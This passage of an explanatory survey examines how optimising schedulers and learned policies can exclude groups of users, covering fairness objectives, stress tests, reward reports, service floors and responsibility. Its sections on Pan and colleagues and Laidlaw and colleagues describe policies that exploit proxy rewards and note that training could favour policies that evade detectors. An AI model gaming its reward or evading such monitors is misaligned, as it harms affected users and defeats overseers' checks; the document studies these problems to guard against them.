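Stand-ins reduced the error in five of the seven tests, and in one of them gender worked almost as well as race itself. But the benefit depended on the definition of fairness. When the researchers instead required the classifier to recognise deserving cases equally often in every group, using gender as a stand-in lowered the error for race only from 8.66 to 8.53, while using race itself lowered it to 4.71.

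In the tests with languages and countries, correcting for even the real groups made the results worse, because some groups had so few examples that the corrections fitted chance features of the training data. When Gupta and colleagues corrected only the ten largest groups, each with at least 300 examples, the error fell slightly below its starting level. However, most of the remaining error was in the smaller groups they had left out. A sparsely populated region could also have too few records for a reliable correction.

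Gupta and colleagues also show that correcting for stand-in groups can reduce both fairness and accuracy if no version of the classifier is fair to both the stand-in groups and the real ones. An operator without data on the real groups can't easily tell whether such a version exists.

Worst-case training gives more weight to the examples with the largest errors, so it doesn't need users to be sorted into groups. Hashimoto and colleagues used a method of this type in their autocomplete study, where it kept more minority users in the simulation than ordinary training did. But if some records are garbled, their large errors attract the extra weight instead, and requests that never reach the log get no weight. The designer also has to decide how small a group to protect. If training minimises the average error of the worst-served 10% of users, a group that makes up 0.4% of all users is at most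 4% of that tenth, and gains for the others can outweigh its losses.

An auditor could use the same idea to look for systematic exclusion. Each week, the operator could list the 1% of terminals with the highest share of failed requests. If failures were random, only about 1% of the terminals on one week's list would appear on the next. If 60% did, the same users would be losing service repeatedly, and staff could look for what they had in common, though some might just have broken terminals.

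### Testing under shortage

A test at normal load can miss exclusion, because a scheduler that maximises the number of users served drops no one until capacity runs short. Suppose a satellite beam has 150 seconds of airtime to share among 90 users who need one second each and 10 distant users who need four each. Serving everyone takes 130 seconds. If airtime falls below that, the scheduler serves the users who need the least first, so distant users are the first to lose service.

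| Capacity lost | Airtime (s) | Nearby users served | Distant users served | Served overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 150 | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 135 | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| 20% | 120 | 90 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 97% |
| 30% | 105 | 90 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 93% |
| 40% | 90 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% |

A test with 10% less capacity would reveal no problem, while one with 40% less would do so only if the operator reported the distant users separately, since 90% overall might look good in a crisis. The operator therefore has to test several levels of shortage and break down the results of each by user group.

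Problems can also cut off users in combination. Suppose jamming raises the airtime each distant user needs from four seconds to six. At full capacity, the beam can still just serve everyone. If the beam also loses 10% of its capacity, three of the ten distant users lose service, although neither problem alone would have cut off anyone.

An essay in The Space Review recommends that satellite operators stress-test their AI policies against regional conflicts, sanctions on important markets, coordinated jamming and sudden surges in humanitarian demand. It also recommends that boards ask how quickly people could override those policies, which an exercise could measure. The essay reports no results from such tests. But Fang and colleagues in effect ran a stress test when they doubled demand and removed the largest generator in their grid simulation. It showed that the cheapest plan would take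 almost all the power from one place.

A stress test can miss failures that its scenarios leave out. In 2021 the Texas utilities had plans for rotating outages, but the grid operator ordered cuts too large for the rotation to work. People also behave differently in a crisis, for example by resending failed requests, which adds to the load. A test whose simulated users send each request only once would understate the shortage.

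### Comparing a new policy with a trusted one

More capable policies can also behave differently from the ones an operator has already tested. Because these changes can be sudden, Pan and colleagues created a task for detecting harmful policies without measuring the true reward. The detector receives a trusted policy that people have checked and that earns an acceptable, though not optimal, true reward. It then classifies another policy as acceptable or problematic.

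The researchers used policies of different sizes from their traffic and COVID simulators. One of them labelled the policies by their true reward, and the team left out any that were hard to classify, which left 74 policies in five tasks.

Each detector runs the unknown policy and checks at regular intervals what the trusted policy would do in the same situation. It then measures how far apart their choices are. One of the two measures is the Hellinger distance. If the policies choose among a few actions with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$, it is

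$$H = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2$$

If the trusted policy accelerates 90% of the time and brakes 10%, while the other policy does the reverse, the distance is 0.4. Identical policies score 0, and policies that never choose the same action score 1. The other measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares each policy's probabilities with the average of the two. The detector scores the whole run by either the mean distance or the difference between the largest and smallest distances.

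The percentages in the table show how often a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merge, velocity instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Merge, velocity near the merge only | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
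| Merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, no political cost | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. Both detectors that averaged over the whole run did little better than guessing on the policies that stopped cars on the ramp to raise mean velocity. Using the range worked better on those policies and in the COVID simulator, perhaps because some harmful policies differ sharply from the trusted one at only a few moments, which an average would hide.

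An operator would also have to choose a score above which to reject a policy. Pan and colleagues don't report error rates for a fixed threshold. They report the best F-1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that were problematic with the share of problematic policies that were flagged, at whichever threshold gives the highest value. For four of the tasks, these scores and the number of policies reveal how many errors the best detector made:

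- In the COVID task, it caught all six problematic policies and wrongly flagged one of the seven acceptable ones.
- In the bottleneck task, it caught all nine but flagged two of the three acceptable ones.
- When the proxy covered only velocity near the merge, it caught all nine but flagged four of the seven acceptable ones.
- In the merge with the wrong weights, it could do no better than flag all ten policies, including the three acceptable ones.

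For the merge with mean velocity, no combination of correct and incorrect flags could produce the reported score of 0.842. Even the error counts for the other tasks are optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the labels. An operator facing a new policy would have to choose it in advance.

These detectors also measure how much a policy differs from the trusted policy, whether or not the difference is harmful. They would flag a policy that served a neglected district better than the trusted policy does just as readily as one that cut the district off. A harmful policy that treats most users normally may differ little from the trusted policy overall, so the detectors could miss it. An operator could make such a policy easier to detect by comparing the two policies' choices separately for each region.

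Pan and colleagues suggest that developers could also use detectors during training to discourage unwanted behaviour. They say the detectors would then have to be hard to evade, because training would favour policies that avoid detection.

### Recording what the system optimises

An operator that often changes the objective can lose track of which version caused a problem and why anyone chose it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a document that the operator updates throughout a system's life. The document describes the goal, the quantities in the reward, and the quantities that staff monitor but the system does not optimise. It also lists who is affected, how they can object, how the operator tested the system and what would trigger a review. A changelog records each revision and the reason for it.

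The paper illustrates this with software that manages traffic at a motorway exit in California by recommending speed changes to connected self-driving cars. Its reward is based on collisions, steady speeds and safe following distances. Officials from the state transport department and two cities meet every six weeks to review it.

One of the two faults in the illustration is that the simulation used for training covered only 500 metres of road, too short for realistic traffic jams to form. Once the system was running, its average reward was lower than predicted. This prompted a technical review, and the engineers extended the simulated road to 800 metres.

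The system also slowed diesel vehicles and increased congestion for them. The average reward did not reveal this fault, which was discovered through public complaints. It had existed since version 0.1, but the report first recorded it in version 0.3 and did not list it as a known failure until version 0.6. By then nobody had fixed it, and the system still met the desired thresholds on its main performance measures.

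The document recorded when the operator knew about the fault and what staff did next, but it did not detect the fault. After the complaints, officials began monitoring diesel traffic separately and set up a task force. In the satellite scenario, a similar report could list availability by region as a quantity to monitor and require a review if any region fell below 95% for an hour.

Gilbert and colleagues also wrote reports for real systems, but as researchers rather than as the companies running them. For BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, they used public documents and corresponded with its designers. Their report on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, traces its changes from 1997 to 2015. In their report on MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, they note that the flow of data is poorly documented and leave the section on limitations blank. Outsiders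 can't complete a report like this unless the developer shares the information.

### When retraining improves the wrong score

Scarone describes simulations of lending in which the usual performance scores can improve when a model is retrained on new data, even though an operator might expect a problem to lower them. In each round, the lender approves the applicants its model predicts will repay. It sees what happens to those loans but never finds out whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. It then retrains the model for the next round.

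Scarone compares seven ways of handling the rejected applicants, using three credit datasets and two types of model. One method labels them with the model's own predictions and adds them to the training data. It had the highest accuracy in all six combinations, although it had no information about whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. A model trained on everyone's true outcomes was less accurate than one trained only on approved applicants, because the full data included harder cases. A lender that judged the methods by accuracy would therefore choose a bad one.

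The problem was visible in the training data of one dataset, in which 22% of all applicants defaulted. After ten rounds, the default rate in the training data was 17.1% if the lender used only approved applicants and 26.8% if it also used the model's own predictions. The true rate would be harder for a live lender to calculate, because it wouldn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have defaulted.

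Scarone proposes approving a small share of rejected applicants to see whether they repay. Approving 2% to 5% was enough to show how badly the data had been distorted. Approving all of them lowered accuracy by only 1.5% and led to a 16% improvement in a measure of how many rejected applicants would really have defaulted.

A network operator could run a similar test. Suppose a scheduler refuses 10,000 requests a day from a mountain district because it estimates that each would take four seconds of airtime. The operator could serve 200 of them, chosen at random. If these took only 1.5 seconds each, the scheduler would have been refusing the rest because of an outdated estimate. The test would then use 300 seconds of airtime a day. During a shortage, that airtime would come from other users, so it might be better to run the test before a shortage begins.

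The operator should also check the estimates in detail. *Lost in the Funnel* shows mathematically why a small overall error after selection can be misleading.

*Lost in the Funnel* (2026) analyses systems that score candidates and keep only some of them. In these systems, overestimates in one range of scores can cancel out underestimates in another. If a scheduler overestimates the airtime for the mountain district by two seconds per request and underestimates it by the same amount for an equally busy valley, its average error is zero.

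### What only live use can show

Even a long series of successful tests leaves some risk. If 300 randomly chosen simulated crises produce no cut-off, the true rate could still be about 1%, because a 1% chance per crisis gives a 5% chance of none in 300. Engineers also choose the scenarios they think of rather than a random sample, so the calculation doesn't cover the ones they miss.

Tests before release also cover only the released version. An operator that retrains the policy every six weeks, as in the traffic illustration, will run eight or nine new versions a year. Users can change their behaviour too. In the same illustration, the software indirectly sent traffic through a neighbouring city that was not part of the regular meetings, and its residents complained. Gilbert and colleagues call such effects exogenous feedback and argue that designers can't include all of them in a reward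 or predict them.

Live monitoring records how the current version treats real users under real demand. If it relies only on their requests, however, it cannot distinguish a region whose residents have given up from one where nobody needs service. An operator can tell them apart by placing test terminals in each region that send a request every minute. If five requests in a row fail, staff know within about five minutes that something is wrong, even if no resident has tried to connect.

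By the time monitoring detects a cut-off, people in the region may already have missed an emergency call, so monitoring can shorten a cut-off but not prevent it. The test terminals also have to resemble the ones people use. A new terminal with a clear view of the sky might keep its connection while the scheduler drops older ones in the valley below.

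## Changing the objective: fairness terms, guaranteed minimums and limits on optimisation

To stop a scheduler from cutting off groups of users, an operator has to change what it maximises or restrict what it may do. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, mostly in simulations of mobile networks, data caches and roads.

### Fairness at each moment or over a longer period

An alpha-fair objective gives badly served users extra weight, but the operator still has to choose the period over which to add up each user's service. Si Salem and colleagues distinguish two versions. Slot-fairness scores the fairness of every time slot separately and averages the scores. Horizon-fairness averages each user's benefit over the whole period and scores the result once:

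$$\text{slot: } \max_x \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} F_\alpha\big(u_t(x)\big) \qquad \text{horizon: } \max_x F_\alpha\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the allocation, $u_t(x)$ lists what each user gains from it in slot $t$, and $F_\alpha$ is the alpha-fair sum.

An example from the paper shows why the second version sacrifices less of the total gain. The operator chooses one fixed setting $x$. In odd slots the two users gain $1+x$ and $1-x$. In even slots both gain $1+x$. The second user therefore averages 1 whatever the setting, while the first gains from every increase in $x$. Under horizon-fairness, the best setting is the highest $x$ available, which also maximises the total. Under slot-fairness with $\alpha = 1$, the best setting is $x = 0.5$, because the second user's loss in the odd slots carries more weight than the gain that makes up for it in the even ones.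 The total at $x = 0.5$ is 17% below the maximum if $x$ can go up to 1, and 50% below if $x$ can go up to 3.

Si Salem and colleagues propose a policy that gives each user a weight. In every slot, the policy shifts the allocation towards a higher weighted total benefit. It then raises the weight of users who gained less than their weight implies and lowers it for those who gained more. With $\alpha = 1$, a user whose average benefit is half of another's ends up with twice the weight. The guarantee tightens slowly, since halving the worst-case gap to the best fixed allocation takes about four times as many slots, and the paper proves that no policy can improve on that rate.

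They tested the idea on simulated caches, which store copies of popular files near the people who request them. With two to four cache owners sharing a network, horizon-fairness reduced the total benefit by less than 4% at every setting of $\alpha$ from 1 to 3. That is far less than the 45% lost under proportional fairness in the two-user radio example, but no cache owner took ten times as many resources to serve as another. The loss grew with $\alpha$ and with the number of owners.

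Horizon-fairness achieves this saving by letting users receive too little service for a while. At $x = 1$ in the example, the second user gets nothing in every odd slot, and horizon-fairness counts this as no loss. Likewise, a district that loses service for three days and gets 11% more than usual for the other 27 has a normal monthly average. Si Salem and colleagues assume that users can accept a temporary shortfall, which is reasonable for file downloads but not for emergency calls. They leave open whether a policy can be set anywhere between the two versions, for example to guarantee fairness within every ten minutes.

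### Service floors and the price of missing them

A service floor is a guaranteed minimum that the optimiser may not trade away. *SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO* (2026) uses floors to save electricity in mobile networks. It warns that a policy trained only to minimise energy may choose low-power settings that slow the network or break the operator's promises to its customers. It therefore minimises expected energy use subject to three limits:

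$$\mathbb{E}[V(t)] \le \epsilon_{\text{sla}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D(t)] \le \epsilon_d, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R(t)] \ge \epsilon_r$$

$V$ is the rate of broken promises, $D$ is delay and $R$ is throughput.

Suppose the operator in the two-user radio example guarantees user B 0.2 megabits per second (Mb/s). The best way to meet the guarantee is to give B 20% of the time. A then receives 8 Mb/s, and the total drops from 10 to 8.2 Mb/s. This 18% loss is much smaller than the 45% loss under proportional fairness, because the minimum protects B only up to a fixed level.

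In a large network a learning algorithm usually can't solve for this split directly. A common method is to add a price $\lambda$ for missing the floor. If $t$ is A's share of the time, the policy maximises

$$10t + (1-t) + \lambda\big[(1-t) - 0.2\big]$$

After each round, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ by the amount B fell short of the floor, or lowers it by the amount B received above it, but never below zero.

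The scheduler starts with $\lambda = 0$ and gives B nothing, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.2 a round. Serving B instead of A for one second loses 10 megabits and gains one, so the scheduler doesn't switch until $\lambda$ passes 9, after about 45 rounds. It then serves B for a whole round, which lowers $\lambda$ by 0.8, and returns to A until $\lambda$ passes 9 again. B ends up with about one round in five, an average of 0.2 Mb/s. The method therefore meets the guarantee in the long run, but B gets no service for about the first 45 rounds, which would be 45 minutes if each round lasted a minute.

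*SliceFed* (2026) uses this approach to divide radio spectrum between services. Each base station updates three penalty weights alongside its policy, so that it learns to stay within limits on interference and service quality. *Data-driven Online Slice Admission Control and Resource Allocation for 5G and Beyond* (2025) has one penalty weight for degraded service and others for exceeding the capacity of each resource.

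Prices can't make the scheduler meet every floor if the floors together exceed capacity. Suppose the operator has promised A 6 Mb/s, which takes 60% of the airtime, and B 0.5 Mb/s, which takes 50%. Both prices then rise forever, and the scheduler settles where B's price grows ten times as fast as A's, because a second of airtime delivers only a tenth as much to B. A receives 5.99 Mb/s, almost its full floor, while B receives 0.40 Mb/s, a fifth less than its floor. The user who needs more airtime per megabit loses out again, this time because the algorithm measures shortfalls in megabits, and taking a second from A adds ten times as many missing megabits as taking one from B. If the algorithm measured each shortfall as a percentage of the floor, A would fall about 10% short and B about 8%.

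An operator can avoid some of this by refusing new customers whose floors it couldn't honour. But that doesn't help when capacity shrinks after the operator has made its promises, as in the satellite scenario. The operator then needs a rule for which floors to relax first, and by how much.

Laidlaw and colleagues object more generally that constrained learning "simply shifts the difficulty" from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. For example, a guaranteed minimum level of service for each region protects a badly served region, but not the owners of old terminals scattered across all regions.

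### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues' own remedy doesn't require anyone to list what could go wrong. They train a policy on the proxy reward but penalise it for straying from the reference policy, which in the traffic simulator is the human-driving model. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in each combination of situation and action, with later moments counting for less. The training objective is to maximise

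$$J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - c\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right]$$

where $J(\pi, \tilde{R})$ is the average proxy reward. The term $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, is zero when both policies spend their time in the same way. It becomes very large when the new policy often does something the reference policy hardly ever does.

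Suppose human drivers spend 0.1% of their time stopped on the ramp, and the learned policy's cars spend 10%. If everything else stays in proportion, $\chi^2$ is about 9.8. If humans stopped there only 0.001% of the time, $\chi^2$ would be about 1,000, and the penalty, which uses its square root, would be about ten times as large. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which developers use more often, would rise only from 0.37 to 0.83. It therefore does less to discourage the rare situations in which a proxy is most likely to fail.

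The theory also suggests how strong the penalty should be. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that true reward improves on the reference policy by at least

$$\frac{\sigma_R}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde{R}) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy and $\sigma$ is the spread of each. With a correlation of 0.8 and the first ramp example, the proxy would have to rise by almost 1.9 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty, so they set $c = \sigma_{\tilde{R}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$.

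A simpler method would compare the two policies' actions in each situation, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue that small differences in action can add up. In the blood-glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step brought patients to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Similarly, if a satellite's scheduler used 1% more of the battery on each orbit than the solar panels replaced, every decision would look almost normal, but the battery would be half empty after 50 orbits, or a little over three days. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a minimum level of true reward.

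Comparing how policies spend their time is harder, because nobody can directly calculate the share of time spent on each situation and action in a large system. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network to tell the new policy's situations and actions from the reference policy's. The more clearly an action belongs to the new policy, the more they subtract from its reward. They alternate between updating this network and the policy's own.

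The table shows the median true reward in the traffic simulator, in thousands, with mean velocity as the proxy.

| Policy | True reward | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Velocity only, no penalty | −57.38 | 3.53 |
| Human-driving model | −2.28 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on actions, Kullback-Leibler | −1.33 | 0.05 |
| Penalty on actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | 0.10 |
| Penalty on situations, Kullback-Leibler | −1.34 | 22.6 |
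| Penalty on situations, chi-squared | −2.18 | 0.38 |
| Penalty on situations and actions, Kullback-Leibler | −1.25 | 0.06 |
| Penalty on situations and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | 0.05 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | 0.11 |

With the best penalty, a policy trained on a bad proxy achieved about 84% of the improvement over human driving that training on the true reward did. Comparing actions alone achieved 73%, so the traffic results only slightly favour the more complicated method of comparing both situations and actions. The evidence for that method is stronger in the COVID and glucose simulators, where it improved on the reference policy and penalties on actions alone did not. The standard deviation of 22.6 for one method suggests that at least one of its five runs went badly wrong.

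These figures use whichever penalty strength gave the highest true reward. An operator who could measure the true reward that well would have little need for a proxy. The recommended formula for $c$ has a similar problem because it depends on the correlation with the true reward. However, the chi-squared penalties worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

The method also preserves the reference policy's faults. If the old scheduler spent 0.1% of its time serving a poor district and a new one would spend 10%, the penalty is the same as for the cars on the ramp. An operator that wants to end an existing exclusion has to correct the reference policy first or choose a different one.

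### Checks while the system runs

All of these methods shape a policy during training. A runtime check instead inspects each action just before the system carries it out. *SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) presents one for mobile networks that divide their capacity into slices, each reserved for one type of service. A learned policy proposes how much capacity each slice should get, and a separate model, trained on past data, predicts the resulting latency. If the model predicts that any slice would exceed its latency limit, the check replaces the proposal with the closest allocation predicted to be safe.

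Suppose the policy proposes shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the model predicts that the third slice will be too slow. If both 45/30/25 and 30/30/40 would be safe, the check picks the first because it is closer to the proposal. This preserves most of the policy's efficiency.

In tests that included real virtual-reality gaming traffic, the system violated the moment-by-moment latency limit up to 93% less often than the comparison methods and used up to 22% less capacity. A check is particularly useful when a policy goes on learning after release. Nagib and colleagues point out that without one, the policy may make thousands of poor decisions before it adapts to conditions it didn't meet in training.

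However, the limit applies to the average latency of a slice's users, so the check can allow an allocation that leaves one user waiting far longer than the rest. The latency model can also be wrong in a shortage unlike any in its training data. The published algorithm has no rule for when no allocation is safe, and guaranteed minimums have the same gap when they exceed capacity.

*On-Orbit Space AI* (Wang, 2026), a survey of AI on satellites, recommends hard limits, monitoring and cautious fallback behaviour for learned systems, as well as updates that are released in stages and can be reversed. If an operator updates a few low-orbit satellites first, each region they pass over gets the new policy for only a few minutes at a time. A policy that neglects one region would therefore cause only brief, scattered failures there, which are less harmful than a long cut-off but harder to notice.

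People can set a scheduler's rules beforehand, but they can't review its decisions one by one. The scheduler in the satellite simulation by Xie and colleagues assigns beams every 2 milliseconds, so it makes 15,000 decisions in the 30 seconds that an engineer might need to read an alert and press a button. The rules can set out which guaranteed minimums to relax first, how bad a region's service may get before the system switches to a simpler scheduler, and who may order the switch at night. The simpler scheduler also has to be fast. Nagib and colleagues criticise an earlier design because its fallback, a hand-written rule, had to search through too many options to run in real time.

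### Why equal spending can mean fewer rides

A simple fairness rule can hurt the people it is meant to help. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2024) examines a hypothetical programme of free rides to court. In the United States, someone who misses a court date may be arrested and jailed for weeks or months. The cheapest way to prevent missed dates is to give rides to the people whose chance of appearing would rise most per dollar, which favours those who live near the courthouse.

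The researchers simulated this with records of 65,193 court dates from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer. They assumed that a ride costs $5 a mile each way and that everyone who gets one appears in court. With a budget of $50,000 a year, the programme would spend an average of $6.86 per White client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live further from court.

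Requiring equal spending on the two groups would remove this gap but reduce the total number of rides. Suppose 200 clients live near the court and their rides cost $10 each, while another 200 live far away and their rides cost $40. A budget of $2,000 buys 200 rides if it all goes to the near group. Equal spending buys 100 rides for the near group and 25 for the far group, 125 in total. Giving both groups the same number of rides buys only 80. If one client in four would otherwise have missed court, the three policies prevent 50, 31 and 20 missed dates respectively. Equal spending corresponds to equal airtime on the radio channel, and equal rides to equal megabits.

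Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose asking people how much of one goal they would give up for another, then optimising for their answers. They express the result as

$$U(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \sum_{g} w_g\,\big|\mathbb{E}[f \mid g] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big|$$

where $r$ is the benefit of the policy's decisions, $f$ is something people want to keep similar across groups, such as spending per person, and $w_g$ is how much they care about group $g$'s distance from the average. If $w_g$ is zero for every group, only the benefit counts. As the weights grow, the policy approaches equal spending.

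The researchers polled 297 Americans about an invented county with 5,000 Black and 5,000 White clients, in which Black clients lived further from court. Respondents picked one of five ways to divide the budget, each shown with its consequences. The vast majority accepted fewer court appearances in return for more spending on Black clients. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on average, but opinions varied widely within each party.

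The average answer was close to equal spending, so the poll produced roughly the rule that the paper criticises. But respondents chose it knowing the trade-off, and might choose differently in another setting. The spread of opinion is harder to deal with, because someone still has to decide whose preferences count. The poll also asked the general public rather than people facing a court date.

A network operator could run a similar poll before a crisis, using districts instead of racial groups. The calculation takes one or two seconds for a problem with 1,000 types of person, ten groups and five actions. That is too slow for routing individual requests but fast enough to update the weights that a quicker scheduler uses.

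### Tools for the people affected

Every remedy so far depends on an operator that is willing and able to use it. Kulynych and colleagues point out that a provider may profit from shifting burdens onto others. They also think it unlikely that the navigation app Waze, for example, would have the means to account for every resident's needs and every peculiarity of their streets.

"POTs: Protective Optimization Technologies" proposes tools that people can use against an optimising system from outside, without its operator's help. The aim is to eliminate the harm the system causes or, failing that, to reduce it, shift it somewhere less damaging or expose it. Some such tools already exist. For instance, Uber drivers have switched off their apps together so that the shortage of cars would push up fares.

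The paper examines the case of Leonia, New Jersey, a small town beside a bridge into New York City. When the highway was busy, Waze sent so many drivers through Leonia that the town briefly closed its streets to outsiders, a measure later found to be illegal. To find a subtler remedy, Kulynych and colleagues modelled the town as 251 junctions joined by 661 stretches of road. They then calculated which stretches to slow down, for example with speed bumps or traffic lights, so that no route through town would be faster than the highway. The calculation minimises the total length of altered road.

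They estimate that Waze starts sending drivers through Leonia when highway traffic slows to about 31 miles per hour. If the town could make the chosen stretches take up to 25% longer to drive, Waze wouldn't do this until highway traffic slowed to 26 miles per hour. With increases of up to 75%, the threshold would fall to 19 miles per hour. In Lieusaint, a larger French town with the same problem, increases of up to 75% would lower the threshold from 16 miles per hour to below 10.

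No town tested these plans, and the researchers had to assume that Waze always picks the quickest route. The changes would also slow residents' own journeys, and the diverted drivers might end up in the next town.

Residents of a district cut off by a satellite network have fewer options than Leonia, which controls its own streets, because they control neither the satellites nor the radio spectrum. If the scheduler favours long queues, they could send dummy traffic to get served sooner, but in a shortage this would take capacity from other users, some of whom may be just as badly off. They could also record and publish their outages, which would expose the problem, but the operator would still have to fix it.

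## Did nobody choose? Responsibility and law

If residents of a cut-off district publicise their outages, the operator can reply that its software allocated the bandwidth and that nobody decided to exclude them. How far this excuses the operator depends on whether we see the cut-off as an engineering accident, a political choice someone made when setting the objective, or the result of incentives that no single person controls.

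### An accident of engineering

The case for calling the harm an accident is strongest when the objective looked sensible, the tests showed no problem and the engineers fixed the problem once they saw it. *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services*, by Philip, Seshan and colleagues, describes a case like this involving BBR, a congestion control algorithm that Google released in 2016. Such algorithms set how fast a sender transmits over the internet. In Google's published experiment, a BBR connection shared a link with one connection that used an older algorithm, Cubic. BBR took 40% of the bandwidth and left 60%, which seemed generous. Researchers later repeated the experiment with 16 Cubic connections. BBR still took 40%, so the others got less than 4% each, although an equal split would have given all 17 about 6%. Google then changed the algorithm. Philip and colleagues think the unfairness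 was clearly accidental.

Calling something an accident need not excuse anyone. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, discussing the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Safety engineers also look for what the designers failed to control. Leveson and Moses, quoted in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021), trace accidents to inadequate control or enforcement of safety constraints. For a scheduler, the missing constraint might be a guaranteed minimum for each region.

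But engineers can correct an allocation only if they know what it should be. Philip and colleagues report that networking researchers still disagree about whether to aim for max-min or proportional fairness. In the two-user radio example, user B gets 0.91 megabits per second under max-min fairness and 0.5 under proportional fairness. Software that works as its engineers intended could produce either allocation, so testing can't show which one B should get.

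### A political choice in the objective

Choosing between those allocations means deciding how much one person's service is worth compared with another's. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that specifying a reward is often "a decision of public policy". They think public scrutiny of reinforcement learning has to begin before the system runs, because the main risks lie in how designers specify the task. In other kinds of machine learning, they argue, the main risks lie in the outputs, which people can check afterwards. They would like designers of safety-critical systems to become more like civil engineers, whose credentials public authorities certify.

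Dobbe and colleagues explain why more data would not settle the matter. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where a system has yet to learn an existing standard, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not agreed on one. A scheduler can learn to recognise calls to doctors if customers have already agreed that those calls come first. But it cannot learn from data how many faster downloads would justify one village's loss of service if customers have never agreed on an answer.

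Dobbe and colleagues call some of these decisions "hard choices", a term from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, the options are similarly important but so different in kind that they are not equal, yet neither is better. An optimiser still requires a number to compare them, so whoever enters that number decides for everyone. Dobbe and colleagues conclude that the people affected should take part in the decision.

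This argument doesn't depend on anyone meaning harm. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, describes a tomato-harvesting machine that University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. It cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although the harvest grew. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs in the industry.

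Winner knew of nobody who claimed that this was a plot. He argues that it is wrong to say that someone intended the harm in such cases, because the process of technical development has long favoured some interests over others. A scheduler that maximises throughput similarly favours people who already live near good infrastructure.

A group representing farmworkers sued the university for spending public money on research that benefited a few private interests. The university replied that accepting this argument would mean stopping all research with any potential practical use. The reply points to a weakness in the political reading, because calling every technical system political, as Dobbe and colleagues do, doesn't show which designers deserve blame. An engineer who optimises throughput on a network with plenty of spare capacity harms nobody at the time. The engineer is easier to blame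 if a shortage is likely, because the two-user arithmetic shows in advance who would lose service.

### Incentives and many small decisions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that classifying harm as an accident or misuse focuses attention on the last step before it, so an investigator looks for a careless engineer or a malicious user. But in many situations, they say, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

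Satellite operators face these pressures. According to The Space Review, many have large debts, cautious investors and rising insurance costs. They sell to armed forces that expect almost uninterrupted service and to commercial customers who care about price and can go elsewhere. Suppose the sales team promises priority to a large customer, the finance team delays a ground station, and the engineers adopt the throughput target their rivals use. Each decision is defensible, and each team could say that the district would have kept its connection if the other two had acted differently.

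Competition can also discourage an operator from fixing the problem alone. In the radio example, guaranteeing user B at least 0.2 Mb/s lowered total throughput by 18%. If one operator accepts such a loss of throughput and its competitor does not, customers may move to the competitor. A rule that applied to both would remove this disadvantage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that countries can impose such rules through legislatures, regulators and courts, but that no comparable authority exists above them, which matters for satellites that serve many countries.

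Their main example shows that individuals still bear some responsibility when they act under incentives. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. That pressure explains why they turned the brake off, and it would probably have affected anyone who replaced them, but they still chose to do it.

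### Once the operator knows

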